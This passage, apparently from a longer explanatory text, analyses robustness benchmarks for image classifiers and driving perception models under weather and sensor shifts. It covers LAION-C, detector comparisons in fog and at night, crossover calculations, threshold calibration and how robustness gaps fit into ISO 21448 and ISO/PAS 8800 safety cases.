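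CLIP's gains on natural shifts are also uneven. With ViT-B/32, it beat the ordinary model on only two of the seven natural shifts, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The paper describes CLIP as better on every natural shift except ImageNetV2, but its figures support this only for the two ResNets.

Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's gains on natural shifts come partly from training on similar images. To check, they removed test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data. Accuracy then fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on a stylized version of ImageNet. The result fits their suspicion, but they measured resemblance with CLIP's own image features. Images with typical features may also be easier for CLIP to classify, so removing them could lower accuracy even if the training data contained nothing like them.

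### Are the old corruptions still unfamiliar?

Wang and colleagues propose that CLIP does poorly on ImageNet-C because its training data lacked similarly corrupted images. Li and colleagues argue instead that web-trained models have seen such images, since the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in the LAION collection. If so, a high score on ImageNet-C may show only that a model has seen similar corruptions before.

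The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues mostly tested models further trained on ImageNet after web training, so these models had far higher clean accuracy than zero-shot CLIP. A collection can also contain some noisy pictures but few as severe as ImageNet-C's. Finding examples of a corruption shows that it is not entirely new to a model, but not how much the model has trained on it.

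To get a test that is still unfamiliar, Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six deliberately artificial distortions:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the image from small unrelated pictures of matching colour;
- glitched, which shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colour channels;
- vertical lines, which redraws the image as short coloured strokes;
- geometric shapes, which scatters circles, stars and squares over it;
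- stickers, which covers it with patches of other photographs;
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five intensities, to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which makes about 131,000 distorted images. It is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, with a distance of about 70 compared with 40 on FID, a standard measure of how much image collections differ. Li and colleagues also cite models' lower scores on LAION-C as evidence that it is less familiar to them. This evidence is weaker, because they tuned the highest intensities until either people or a reference model did no better than chance.

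The study tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people also classified 600 distorted images each in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The table shows selected accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. Random guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G is the most accurate of the models listed in the results.

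| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H (LAION-trained) | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
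| Best human | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

EVA-G beats the best human on average, but its whole lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers corruptions. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models classify such images partly from the background. A model that guesses "boat" from a visible strip of water is scored as correct, but a driving system could not rely on the background in this way to find a pedestrian behind a van.

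ViT-H scores 99.8% on undistorted images sorted into the same 16 categories, so its gap is 42.5 points. The gap would be only 31.3 points if it were measured from the model's published accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Li and colleagues then trained ViT-H further on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions, to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose to 87.7%, while its clean accuracy barely changed, at 99.2%. The gap between the two shrank from 42.5 to 11.5 points, so nearly three quarters of the original gap had come from unfamiliarity with the distortions.

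ImageNet-C still has some use for ranking models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreements, and LAION-C does separate strong models much more clearly. They recommend it as a proxy for how well a model handles unexpected distortions, but its images are unfamiliar because they look like nothing a camera would normally record. They did not test whether models that score well on its mosaics and stickers also lose little accuracy in real fog or snow.

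## How should perception models be compared for use in unfamiliar conditions?

Someone choosing a detector for bad weather mostly wants the one that will work best in it, which may not be the one with the smallest robustness gap. The two criteria can lead to very different choices, as they do for the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear daytime scenes.

YOLO11m appeared in earlier examples. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8m are the small and medium versions of an older YOLO release. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer to predict boxes. The table gives each model's mAP50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap and retention compare a model's score in clear conditions with its average over the four adverse conditions.

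| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Adverse average | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 | 43.7 | 16.5 | 72.6% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 | 50.1 | 16.9 | 74.8% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 50.9 | 17.2 | 74.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 | 45.0 | 11.0 | 80.4% |
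| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 | 19.2 | 8.8 | 68.6% |

DETR has the smallest gap, Faster R-CNN has the highest retention, and YOLO11m has the highest score in adverse weather.

### Which winner should a buyer choose?

DETR's small gap is weak evidence of robustness. It scores only 28.0 in clear weather, so it has few points to lose, and it still loses almost a third of them. Even at night, its worst condition, YOLO11m scores higher than DETR does in clear weather. All five detectors were trained for 100 epochs at the same learning rate. That setup may not have suited DETR, so its low score could reflect the training more than the model's design.

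YOLO11m scores higher than Faster R-CNN in clear weather and in all four adverse conditions, by between 3.9 and 12.2 points, but its retention is lower. Mahin and colleagues label its retention "moderately weak" and that of Faster R-CNN "moderately robust", and they credit Faster R-CNN's two-stage design with stronger robustness. If YOLO11m had scored about 63 instead of 68 in clear weather, with no change in bad weather, its retention would have matched that of Faster R-CNN, but a buyer would have gained nothing.

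For a buyer who judges detectors by mAP50, YOLO11m is better than Faster R-CNN whatever the mix of weather. A researcher might still want to find out why Faster R-CNN loses a smaller share of its score.

YOLO11m's lead over YOLOv8m is much less certain, averaging 0.8 points in adverse weather but only 0.2 in snow and 0.01 at night. Each detector was trained only once, with the same random seed. Changing the seed moved the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' image classifier by up to 3.4 points, so it seems best to treat YOLO11m and YOLOv8m as tied until someone repeats the training.

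### Missed objects and false alarms

The adverse-weather mAP score combines results across all confidence cut-offs, but a car uses one at a time, so a buyer also needs to know how a model performs at the cut-off the car will use. At the cut-offs behind the published precision and recall, Faster R-CNN found 433 of the 778 people in the snow images, and YOLO11m found 368. But Faster R-CNN also produced about 930 false "person" boxes, compared with about 90 for YOLO11m.

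Faster R-CNN misses fewer people than YOLO11m, but only at a cut-off that produces ten times as many false alarms. YOLO11m could find more people at a lower cut-off. Its average precision for people in snow is 57.5, and average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, can't exceed the highest recall on that curve. Some cut-off must therefore let YOLO11m find at least about 57% of the people in snow, compared with the 56% Faster R-CNN found. The number of false alarms YOLO11m would produce at that cut-off is unknown.

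A fair comparison would count each detector's misses at the same tolerable rate of false alarms. The right confidence cut-off may also change with the weather. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates whether choosing a separate cut-off for each condition can recover the recall that a fixed detector loses, for a stated increase in false alarms. If it can, part of the drop in recall measured at a single cut-off comes from the choice of cut-off and is easy to fix.

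Mahin and colleagues also measure each detector's expected calibration error, the average difference between its confidence in its boxes and the share of those boxes that are correct. YOLO11m's error was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its confidence was slightly more reliable at night. But the measure covers only the boxes a detector produces. YOLO11m found just 36% of the people in the night images, and the people it missed did not affect the error.

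### How far the study supports these conclusions

The clear images come from BDD100K and the adverse ones from ACDC, so the gaps reflect other differences between the datasets as well as the weather. ACDC's footage comes from several days of driving in Switzerland with an action camera, mostly in towns, while BDD100K's comes from American roads. The ACDC images were also taken only from stretches of video in which the adverse condition was intense. Ordinary drizzle or a well-lit street at night may therefore reduce a detector's accuracy less than these results suggest.

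ACDC's images of the same routes in normal conditions would allow an evaluator to separate the two effects:

total gap = (clear BDD100K score − normal ACDC score) + (normal ACDC score − adverse ACDC score)

The first bracket is the effect of changing datasets, and the second is closer to the effect of the weather. Suppose Faster R-CNN scored 65 on ACDC's normal images and YOLO11m scored 70 (both figures are invented). Faster R-CNN would then lose its advantage on both measures, with a weather gap of 20.0 points and a retention of 69%, compared with 19.1 points and 73% for YOLO11m. The scores in adverse weather would stay the same, so a matched baseline could change which detector looks most robust but not which one scored highest in snow.

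Some evidence suggests that the BDD100K baseline makes Faster R-CNN look more robust than it is. The detector scored 4.0 points higher on ACDC's fog images than on BDD100K's clear-weather images, and its score on trucks rose from 47.9 to 60.9. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the fog images contain 401 trucks. The ACDC trucks were probably easier for Faster R-CNN to detect for some reason other than the fog.

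Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as a drop of zero, so their published table of drops doesn't show that Faster R-CNN improved in fog. Their retention index does count this improvement. The model's four published drops average 21.4%, while the index implies an average loss of 19.6%.

Some results also depend on very few objects. The fog images contain only 23 buses, and YOLO11m's average precision on buses was 7 points higher in fog than in clear weather. Without the bus class, its mean score would have fallen by 1.5 points in fog instead of rising by 0.6. The published drop is 0.00%, even though the model's score on people fell by 6.5 points.

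Faster R-CNN has a higher average precision than YOLO11m in only two of the 16 combinations of object class and adverse condition, trucks at night and buses in snow. Faster R-CNN found nine of the 22 trucks at night, and YOLO11m found five. Even if those five were all among the nine, the detectors would differ on only four trucks. If each detector were equally likely to be the one that found each of these four, one of them would find all four an eighth of the time.

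*ACDC* lists 1,000 rain images, 500 of them with public labels, while Mahin and colleagues list 1,661. The extra images may come from a later release, but a buyer who cares about rain should ask which images the rain test used.

### When should the gap affect the choice?

The gap becomes relevant when one model is better in clean conditions and another is better under the shift. Suppose detector A misses 10% of objects in clear weather and 15% in fog, while detector B misses 6% and 25%. If f is the share of objects that the car meets in fog, then

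misses of A = 10 + 5f
misses of B = 6 + 19f

in per cent. The multipliers of f, 5 and 19, are the two robustness gaps.

| Share of objects met in fog | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| 28.6% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15.5% |

B misses fewer objects overall until fog accounts for about 29% of them. In general, the crossover is

f* = B's advantage in clear weather / (B's gap − A's gap) = 4 / (19 − 5) = 0.286

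B's larger gap is a good reason to reject it in a very foggy place and a poor one almost anywhere else.

Fog's share should be measured in objects rather than driving hours, because miss rates are calculated per object. If fog covers 40% of driving hours but the car meets only a third as many objects per hour in fog as in other conditions, fog accounts for about 18% of the objects, and B is still the better choice.

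Misses in fog may also be more dangerous, for instance if the safety driver can't see the object either. If each one counts k times as much as a miss in clear weather, the crossover becomes 4 / (4 + 10k), where 10 is A's advantage in fog. With k = 3, it falls to about 12%.

A crossover is only as precise as the miss rates used to calculate it. If B's 25% miss rate in fog came from 200 objects, its 95% interval would be about 19% to 31%, even if the sightings were independent. With the other three rates held fixed, the crossover could then be anywhere from 20% to 50%. A buyer who expects 5% of objects to appear in fog can ignore this uncertainty, but one who expects 30% needs more foggy test images.

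The buyer may also be able to use B in clear weather and A in fog. This would give miss rates of 6% and 15%, provided the car can recognise fog reliably and run both detectors.

If a third detector, C, missed 8% of objects in clear weather and 14% in fog, its gap of 6 points would be larger than A's 5. But C would miss fewer objects than A in both conditions, so it would be the better choice however often fog occurred. The choice between YOLO11m and Faster R-CNN is similar when they are compared on mAP50.

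### Detectors that combine cameras and lidar

Many driving systems combine camera images with lidar, so evaluators have to consider failures of either sensor or both. *MSC-Bench*, by Hao, Liu and colleagues, applied 16 corruptions at three severities to the nuScenes driving data and tested six detectors that use both sensors. Two of the corruptions simulate weather. Most of the others simulate faults, such as dead cameras, missing lidar beams or interference from another lidar ("crosstalk").

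The resilience score is retention, the fraction of a model's clean nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) that it keeps on average under corruption. Multiplying the resilience score by the clean NDS therefore gives the average corrupted NDS. NDS is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Average corrupted NDS | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 62.1% |
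| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 44.0 | 29.2 | 60.1% |
| CMT | 72.9 | 49.0 | 23.9 | 67.2% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 42.6 | 28.3 | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 40.8 | 28.3 | 59.0% |

Is-Fusion leads on clean data and CMT leads under corruption by all three measures, so their ranking reverses, unlike that of YOLO11m and Faster R-CNN. CMT scores 1.1 points lower than Is-Fusion in clean conditions but 3.0 points higher under the average corruption, so it becomes the better choice once such corruptions affect about 27% of driving. For snow alone, where CMT leads by 7.4 points, the threshold is 13%.

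However, no real road has this benchmark's mix of corruptions. Six of the 16 combine a camera fault with a lidar fault, so each type of lidar fault counts three times. Is-Fusion keeps its lead under four corruptions: motion blur and the three that involve crosstalk. It might therefore suit a fleet whose cars often drive near other lidar-equipped vehicles.

BEVFusion's results also look odd. Losing camera views lowers its retention to 64.5% when the lidar works, but makes no difference when the lidar is faulty. With missing lidar beams, for example, its retention is 30.25% whether or not the cameras also fail. The detector may really behave this way, or some results may be in the wrong column. Hao and colleagues use BEVFusion as the reference for a second, relative score, so an error in its results would affect that score for every other detector.

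The same benchmark tests four models that draw maps of lane markings and road edges from sensor data. The last column covers the loss of two, four or five of the six camera views.

| Map model | Clean mAP | Average corrupted mAP | Retention | mAP with dead cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMap | 74.3 | 37.4 | 50.3% | 28.3 |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 36.7 | 55.3% | 30.9 |
| MBFusion | 66.1 | 33.6 | 50.8% | 34.8 |
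| MapTR | 62.5 | 34.9 | 55.9% | 39.1 |

HIMap has the lowest retention and still the highest average score under corruption, by a small margin. When cameras die, the ranking is exactly the reverse of the ranking on clean data. A buyer who expects bad weather and one who worries about camera failures should therefore choose different models. HIMap is even the best of the four in snow, although it scores only 17.7 there. (Hao and colleagues describe snow as reducing mAP to between 19 and 24, but those figures are percentages of the clean scores.)

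### When adding a camera makes fog worse

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues tested a wider range of detectors, including some that use only lidar or only cameras. They created KITTI-C by corrupting the KITTI driving dataset. On the clean data, the most accurate detector was Focals Conv, which uses both sensors, followed closely by PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar. The table shows average precision on cars.

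| Condition | Focals Conv (lidar and camera) | PV-RCNN (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Fog | 44.6 | 79.5 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 52.4 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 51.6 |
| Strong sunlight | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Average of the 19 corruptions that both faced | 71.3 | 72.6 |

PV-RCNN scores 1.5 points lower than Focals Conv on clean data but 34.9 points higher in fog, so it would be the better choice if fog made up more than about 4% of driving. PV-RCNN also has the higher overall average, but Focals Conv does better on 12 of the 19 shared corruptions and would lead the average if the benchmark had left fog out.

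Dong and colleagues explain that a second sensor helps when only one is affected, but that weather corrupts both. This is plausible, though the size of their fog result calls for some caution. They simulated fog physically for the lidar but used ImageNet-C-style alterations for the camera, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that this kind of simulated camera fog only weakly predicted performance in real fog. Dong and colleagues do report that performance in their synthetic weather was consistent with performance in real weather.

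The results on nuScenes-C, their corrupted version of nuScenes, differ considerably. BEVFusion has the highest mAP on clean data (68.5) and on average under corruption (61.0), although TransFusion beats it in snow (63.3 to 62.8). Simulated rain lowers BEVFusion's score by only 2.3 points, while it lowers Focals Conv's score on KITTI-C by 44.6. The detectors and measures differ, but Dong and colleagues suggest that the losses on nuScenes-C are small mainly because nuScenes already contains rainy scenes. If so, rain is not an unfamiliar condition for a detector trained on nuScenes, and a small loss in rain is weak evidence of how the detector would handle weather missing from its training data.

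Measuring the gap separately for each sensor fault can also show which sensor a detector depends on. On nuScenes-C, noise in the camera images lowers FUTR3D's score by 12.9% and TransFusion's by only 2.5%. But when errors in correcting for the car's own motion distort the lidar data, FUTR3D still scores 31.9, while TransFusion scores only 9.0.

The two benchmarks appear to give conflicting results on whether good clean performance predicts robustness. Dong and colleagues find a high correlation, while Hao and colleagues find no strong one. Much of the conflict comes from their different measures. Dong and colleagues use the score under corruption, for detectors whose clean scores on KITTI range from 7 to 86, while Hao and colleagues use retention, for six detectors whose clean scores are within five points of each other. In Hao and colleagues' data, clean NDS has a correlation of 0.46 with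 retention and 0.68 with corrupted NDS, though six detectors are too few to estimate either well.

Retention can't be compared across the two benchmarks either. Both include a detector called BEVFusion with a clean mAP between 68 and 69. It keeps 89% of its mAP on nuScenes-C and 55% of its NDS in *MSC-Bench*, which has a much larger share of severe sensor failures.

Developers have begun to address these weaknesses. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module for cases in which one sensor's data are missing or corrupted. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) adds one that corrects small errors in the alignment of camera and lidar. With the camera misaligned by one degree and ten centimetres, this module raised NDS from 67.9 to 71.6. A buyer would benefit from the full 3.7-point gain, although only 2.1 points came from a smaller gap between clean and misaligned scores, and the other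 1.6 also appeared on clean data.

### A reporting procedure

These examples suggest a procedure for comparing models:

1. List the conditions the system will meet and estimate each one's share of the objects encountered. Do this before looking at any results, since almost any model can win under some choice of weights.
2. Record each model's training data, including any pretraining, and note which of the test conditions it already covers.
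3. Test every model on the same clean and shifted images, with a clean baseline that matches the shifted set as closely as possible.
4. Choose a tolerable rate of false alarms and compare the models' misses at that rate, alongside mAP or another summary score.
5. For every condition, report the clean score, the shifted score, the gap and the retention, without setting negative gaps to zero. Add the results by class and the number of objects in each.
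6. Give intervals for the gap and for the difference between models, resampling whole drives instead of single frames. Repeat the training with several seeds if the aim is to compare designs and not just finished models.
7. Compare the shifted scores first. If one model is better in every condition that matters, choose it and ignore the gap. If not, calculate the crossover and compare it with the expected exposure.

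Whether the best model is good enough to use is a separate question, which depends on pass marks and on the harm that each kind of miss can cause. The entry for YOLO11m at night would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K |
| Clean test set | 3,563 clear daytime images from BDD100K, not matched by place |
| Shifted test set | 487 night images from ACDC |
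| Clean and shifted mAP50 | 68.2 and 31.7 |
| Gap and retention | 36.5 points and 46.4% |
| Night results by class | Car 65.2, person 41.8, bus 13.9, truck 5.7 |
| Objects in the night images | 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses, 22 trucks |
| Training runs | One |
| Interval for the gap | None published |

Faster R-CNN scores 55.9 in clear weather and 27.8 at night, so it loses 28.2 points and retains 49.6% of its clear-weather score. Comparing all four figures shows that Faster R-CNN loses less at night than the other model but still scores lower.

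## What can a robustness gap contribute to a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. For an automated car, these conditions are called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the developer intends it to drive. A developer might argue, for example, that a shuttle is safe on certain town streets in daylight, below 30 mph and when there is no snow.

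YOLO11m's robustness gap of 36.5 points at night is relevant to a safety case because it suggests that night driving needs its own evidence. But an assessor wants to know how often the shuttle would hit somebody, and estimating that from a drop in mAP takes several more steps.

### From a lower score to a collision

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, lists a lack of robustness to "diverse environmental conditions" among the possible causes. In simplified form, ISO (2022) describes the path to harm as follows:

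1. A triggering condition, such as fog, exposes a weakness in one component.
2. The component's output is wrong. For example, the detector misses a pedestrian.
3. This error, alone or combined with errors elsewhere, makes the car behave hazardously, for instance by not braking.
4. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

A robustness gap measures part of the second step. Whether a missed object leads to the third step depends on how far away it was, how long the detector kept missing it and what the rest of the car did.

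Distance matters because a car needs room to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use the formula

stopping distance in metres = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, a car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain therefore makes the detector's job harder even if its score does not drop at all.

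An average robustness gap does not show how detection varies with distance. Suppose two detectors each find 90% of pedestrians in clear weather and 70% in fog, and the fog images contain equal numbers of pedestrians in each of three distance ranges.

| Distance in fog | Found by detector A | Found by detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 100% | 70% |
| 25–50 m | 90% | 70% |
| 50–75 m | 20% | 70% |
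| All distances | 70% | 70% |

Both detectors have a gap of 20 points. At 30 mph on a dry road, A is the better choice, because it finds 90% of pedestrians while the car can still stop. On a wet road the car has to react at more than 50 metres, where A finds only 20% and B finds 70%.

The average also doesn't show how misses are spread over time. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians in each frame and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in five consecutive frames is about 0.03%. If it misses the same fifth of pedestrians in every frame, that chance is 20%. A tracker, which links detections between frames, can bridge a single missed frame but can't follow a pedestrian the detector has never found.

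Other sensors may detect what a camera misses. If the camera misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and the lidar misses 5%, together they will miss only 1% if their failures are independent. But if the camera also misses every pedestrian the lidar misses, together they will miss 5%. Measuring each sensor's gap separately doesn't show how much their failures overlap. A stored map may also show a stop sign that the camera misses, although Vassilev and colleagues point out that it may not show a temporary one at roadworks or on a school bus.

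The planner, the software that decides how the car moves, can help by slowing the car down. The formula above gives a stopping distance of 25.5 metres at 20 mph on wet asphalt, almost the same as at 30 mph on dry asphalt.

### Five detectors approach a stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, based a test on stopping distance. They simulated a car driving towards a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. At each distance they averaged the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. Passing required the average to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, and not fall below 0.75 afterwards.

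The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction. A large share passed. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun hurt performance the most. The researchers also drove a real car towards a sign partly hidden by a person. The table shows some of the failures, including one from a second, harsher set of simulations.

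| Test | Stopping distance | Average confidence at that distance | Distance at which confidence finally stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | 25.55 m | About 0 | Under 14 m |
| Simulated, rainy night, same ambulance | 25.55 m | Close to 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Simulated, heavy rain and fog, tree partly hiding the sign | 25.55 m | 0.70 | About 8 m |
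| Real car, 10 mph | 6 m | Above 0.75 | About 7 m |
| Real car, 25 mph | 19 m | 0 | About 13 m |

The first failure happened in clear weather, so an evaluator who measured only weather gaps would not have found it. In the 10 mph test, average confidence first passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was about 10 metres away. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a drop could make a car stop braking, yet it would barely change an average over all frames. In the 25 mph test, the detectors became confident roughly six metres too late, which is about half a second at that speed.

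The simulated rain results are probably too favourable, because Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. Their own wet-road figures imply that the detectors would have needed to produce confident detections at about 50 metres.

The study also uses disagreement among the detectors, measured by the standard deviation of their confidences, as a sign of unreliable perception. If three detectors report 0.9 and two report 0, the standard deviation is 0.44, which is a useful warning. If all five report 0, the standard deviation is 0 and gives no warning. This happened in the 25 mph test, where all five missed the sign until the car was too close.

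Vassilev and colleagues recognise this problem and treat low confidence combined with close agreement as a systemic failure. This works in a test, where the evaluator knows there is a sign, but a car in traffic would get the same result from an empty road. The five detectors also learned from the same dataset, COCO, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is still reasonable to be cautious when they disagree.

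The test covers one kind of object, and the simulator's weather is simplified. The real drives support the simulated results only in a general way. Still, whether a model is confident by the stopping distance and stays confident from then on is much closer to what a safety case needs than a drop in mAP.

### The choice of threshold

A detector in a car runs at one confidence threshold, whereas mAP is computed across all of them. Bad weather can lower the confidence of correct boxes, so a threshold that works in sunshine may discard too many of them in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites Oksuz and colleagues (2023), who tuned a detector's thresholds on data like its training data and then tested it on a different driving dataset. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong.

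The paper itself sets a separate threshold for each kind of weather, without retraining the detector, a large YOLOv8 model. It uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that picks a threshold from labelled examples so as to limit the expected error on new ones. For each image, the loss is the share of real objects that the detector misses at a given threshold. With n labelled images from one kind of weather, the method picks the highest threshold for which

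n/(n + 1) × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ miss budget

The paper sets the miss budget at 20%. The extra terms are a safety margin for small samples. With 100 images, the average loss can be at most 19.2%.

The method guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most 20%, provided that the new image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them. Images from a foggy evening in an unfamiliar city may not meet this condition, even if they and the labelled images are all tagged "fog".

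On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather left 25.1% of objects in fog undetected. Separate thresholds kept the miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4% in all four conditions, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days left 28% to 36% of objects undetected at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the budget, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

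The DAWN result shows that part of the recall lost in fog came from the threshold and could be recovered with fairly few false detections. The night result is much less useful, because a planner could hardly brake for each of 117 phantom objects. The detector also missed 11% to 18% of the objects even when the threshold was almost zero, so no threshold could meet a miss budget below that.

A 20% miss budget is also not a safety target, because it is an average over images and counts all objects in an image equally. It therefore gives no particular protection to a pedestrian close to the car.

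The paper goes on to propose a different rule, which asks the user to state how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Call this number λ. If a box has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ × p. It is therefore worth keeping the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

A user who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. When the paper weighted both errors in this way, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no real benefit. The weighted total of errors was between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total with a single threshold. So the weather-specific thresholds in the earlier experiment recovered recall mainly by accepting more false alarms. A user who had decided in advance how many false alarms to accept for each avoided miss could have done about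 as well with one threshold for all weather.

### Can the car trust its confidence in fog?

This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the boxes given a probability of 9% are real. On BDD100K, the paper's probabilities were off by only 0.11 percentage points on average. In DAWN's fog, however, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, and 17% is the right cut-off when a miss is as bad as about five false alarms. A user who considered a miss as bad as ten false alarms would therefore get a system that behaved in fog as if the ratio were five, and it would miss more objects than intended.

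Shift can harm calibration much more than this. Mahin and colleagues found that DETR's confidence was off by an average of 0.44 even in clear weather, and by 0.58 at night. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The YOLO detectors' errors stayed below 0.03 throughout.

A well-calibrated detector can be poor at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) in which recalibrating a detector reduced its calibration error in simulated fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made its bounding boxes less accurate. Even so, better confidence values can help a planner decide when to slow down.

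### What do the standards ask for?

Under ISO 21448, developers set acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. The standard defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and it can be a number or a qualitative judgement. Examples in the standard include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a rate of one accident per X kilometres derived from traffic statistics, with X left unspecified. These criteria describe the car's behaviour on the road, so a detector's robustness gap can only be indirect evidence that the car meets them.

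ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers machine learning in more detail. It extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics. Its introduction explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. A maximum robustness gap for all vehicles would be such a requirement.

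ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on building a separate assurance argument for each project, essentially a safety case for the car's AI components. It has sections on quantitative targets and on designing metrics and thresholds, and it refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a report on assessing the robustness of neural networks, for further guidance. ISO's draft of August 2024 also lists sections on distributional shift and confidence calibration. But the developer has to justify the chosen numbers for the specific vehicle, and hazard analysis covers the whole vehicle and falls outside this document.

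Both documents are voluntary. ISO published the first in June 2022 and marked it for revision in October 2025. It published the second in December 2024 and also lists it as "to be revised". A safety case should therefore name the edition it follows.

### Where could a pass mark come from?

Some researchers attach verdicts to robustness scores directly. Mahin and colleagues sort detectors by their average retention in bad weather:

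| Retention | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Highly robust |
| 0.80–0.89 | Moderately robust |
| 0.70–0.79 | Moderately weak |
| Below 0.70 | Weak |

They offer these bands "for interpretability" in their study and do not derive them from an accident rate or a stopping distance. The bands are harmless as shorthand but would make poor pass marks. DETR scored only 28.0 in clear weather, so an average of 25.2 in bad weather would have earned it a rating of "highly robust". YOLO11m was rated "moderately weak" even though it scored twice that in bad weather.

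The same detector can also get a different verdict if the evaluator includes different conditions. Faster R-CNN has a retention of 0.804 over fog, rain, snow and night, just enough for "moderately robust". Without fog, its retention falls to 0.715 and its verdict becomes "moderately weak", while YOLO11m's retention falls from 0.747 to 0.660, which makes it "weak".

A more defensible pass mark starts from the risk that the developer is prepared to accept and works back to the detector. All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that:

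- the developer accepts at most one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres driven in fog;
- the car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 10,000 kilometres in fog;
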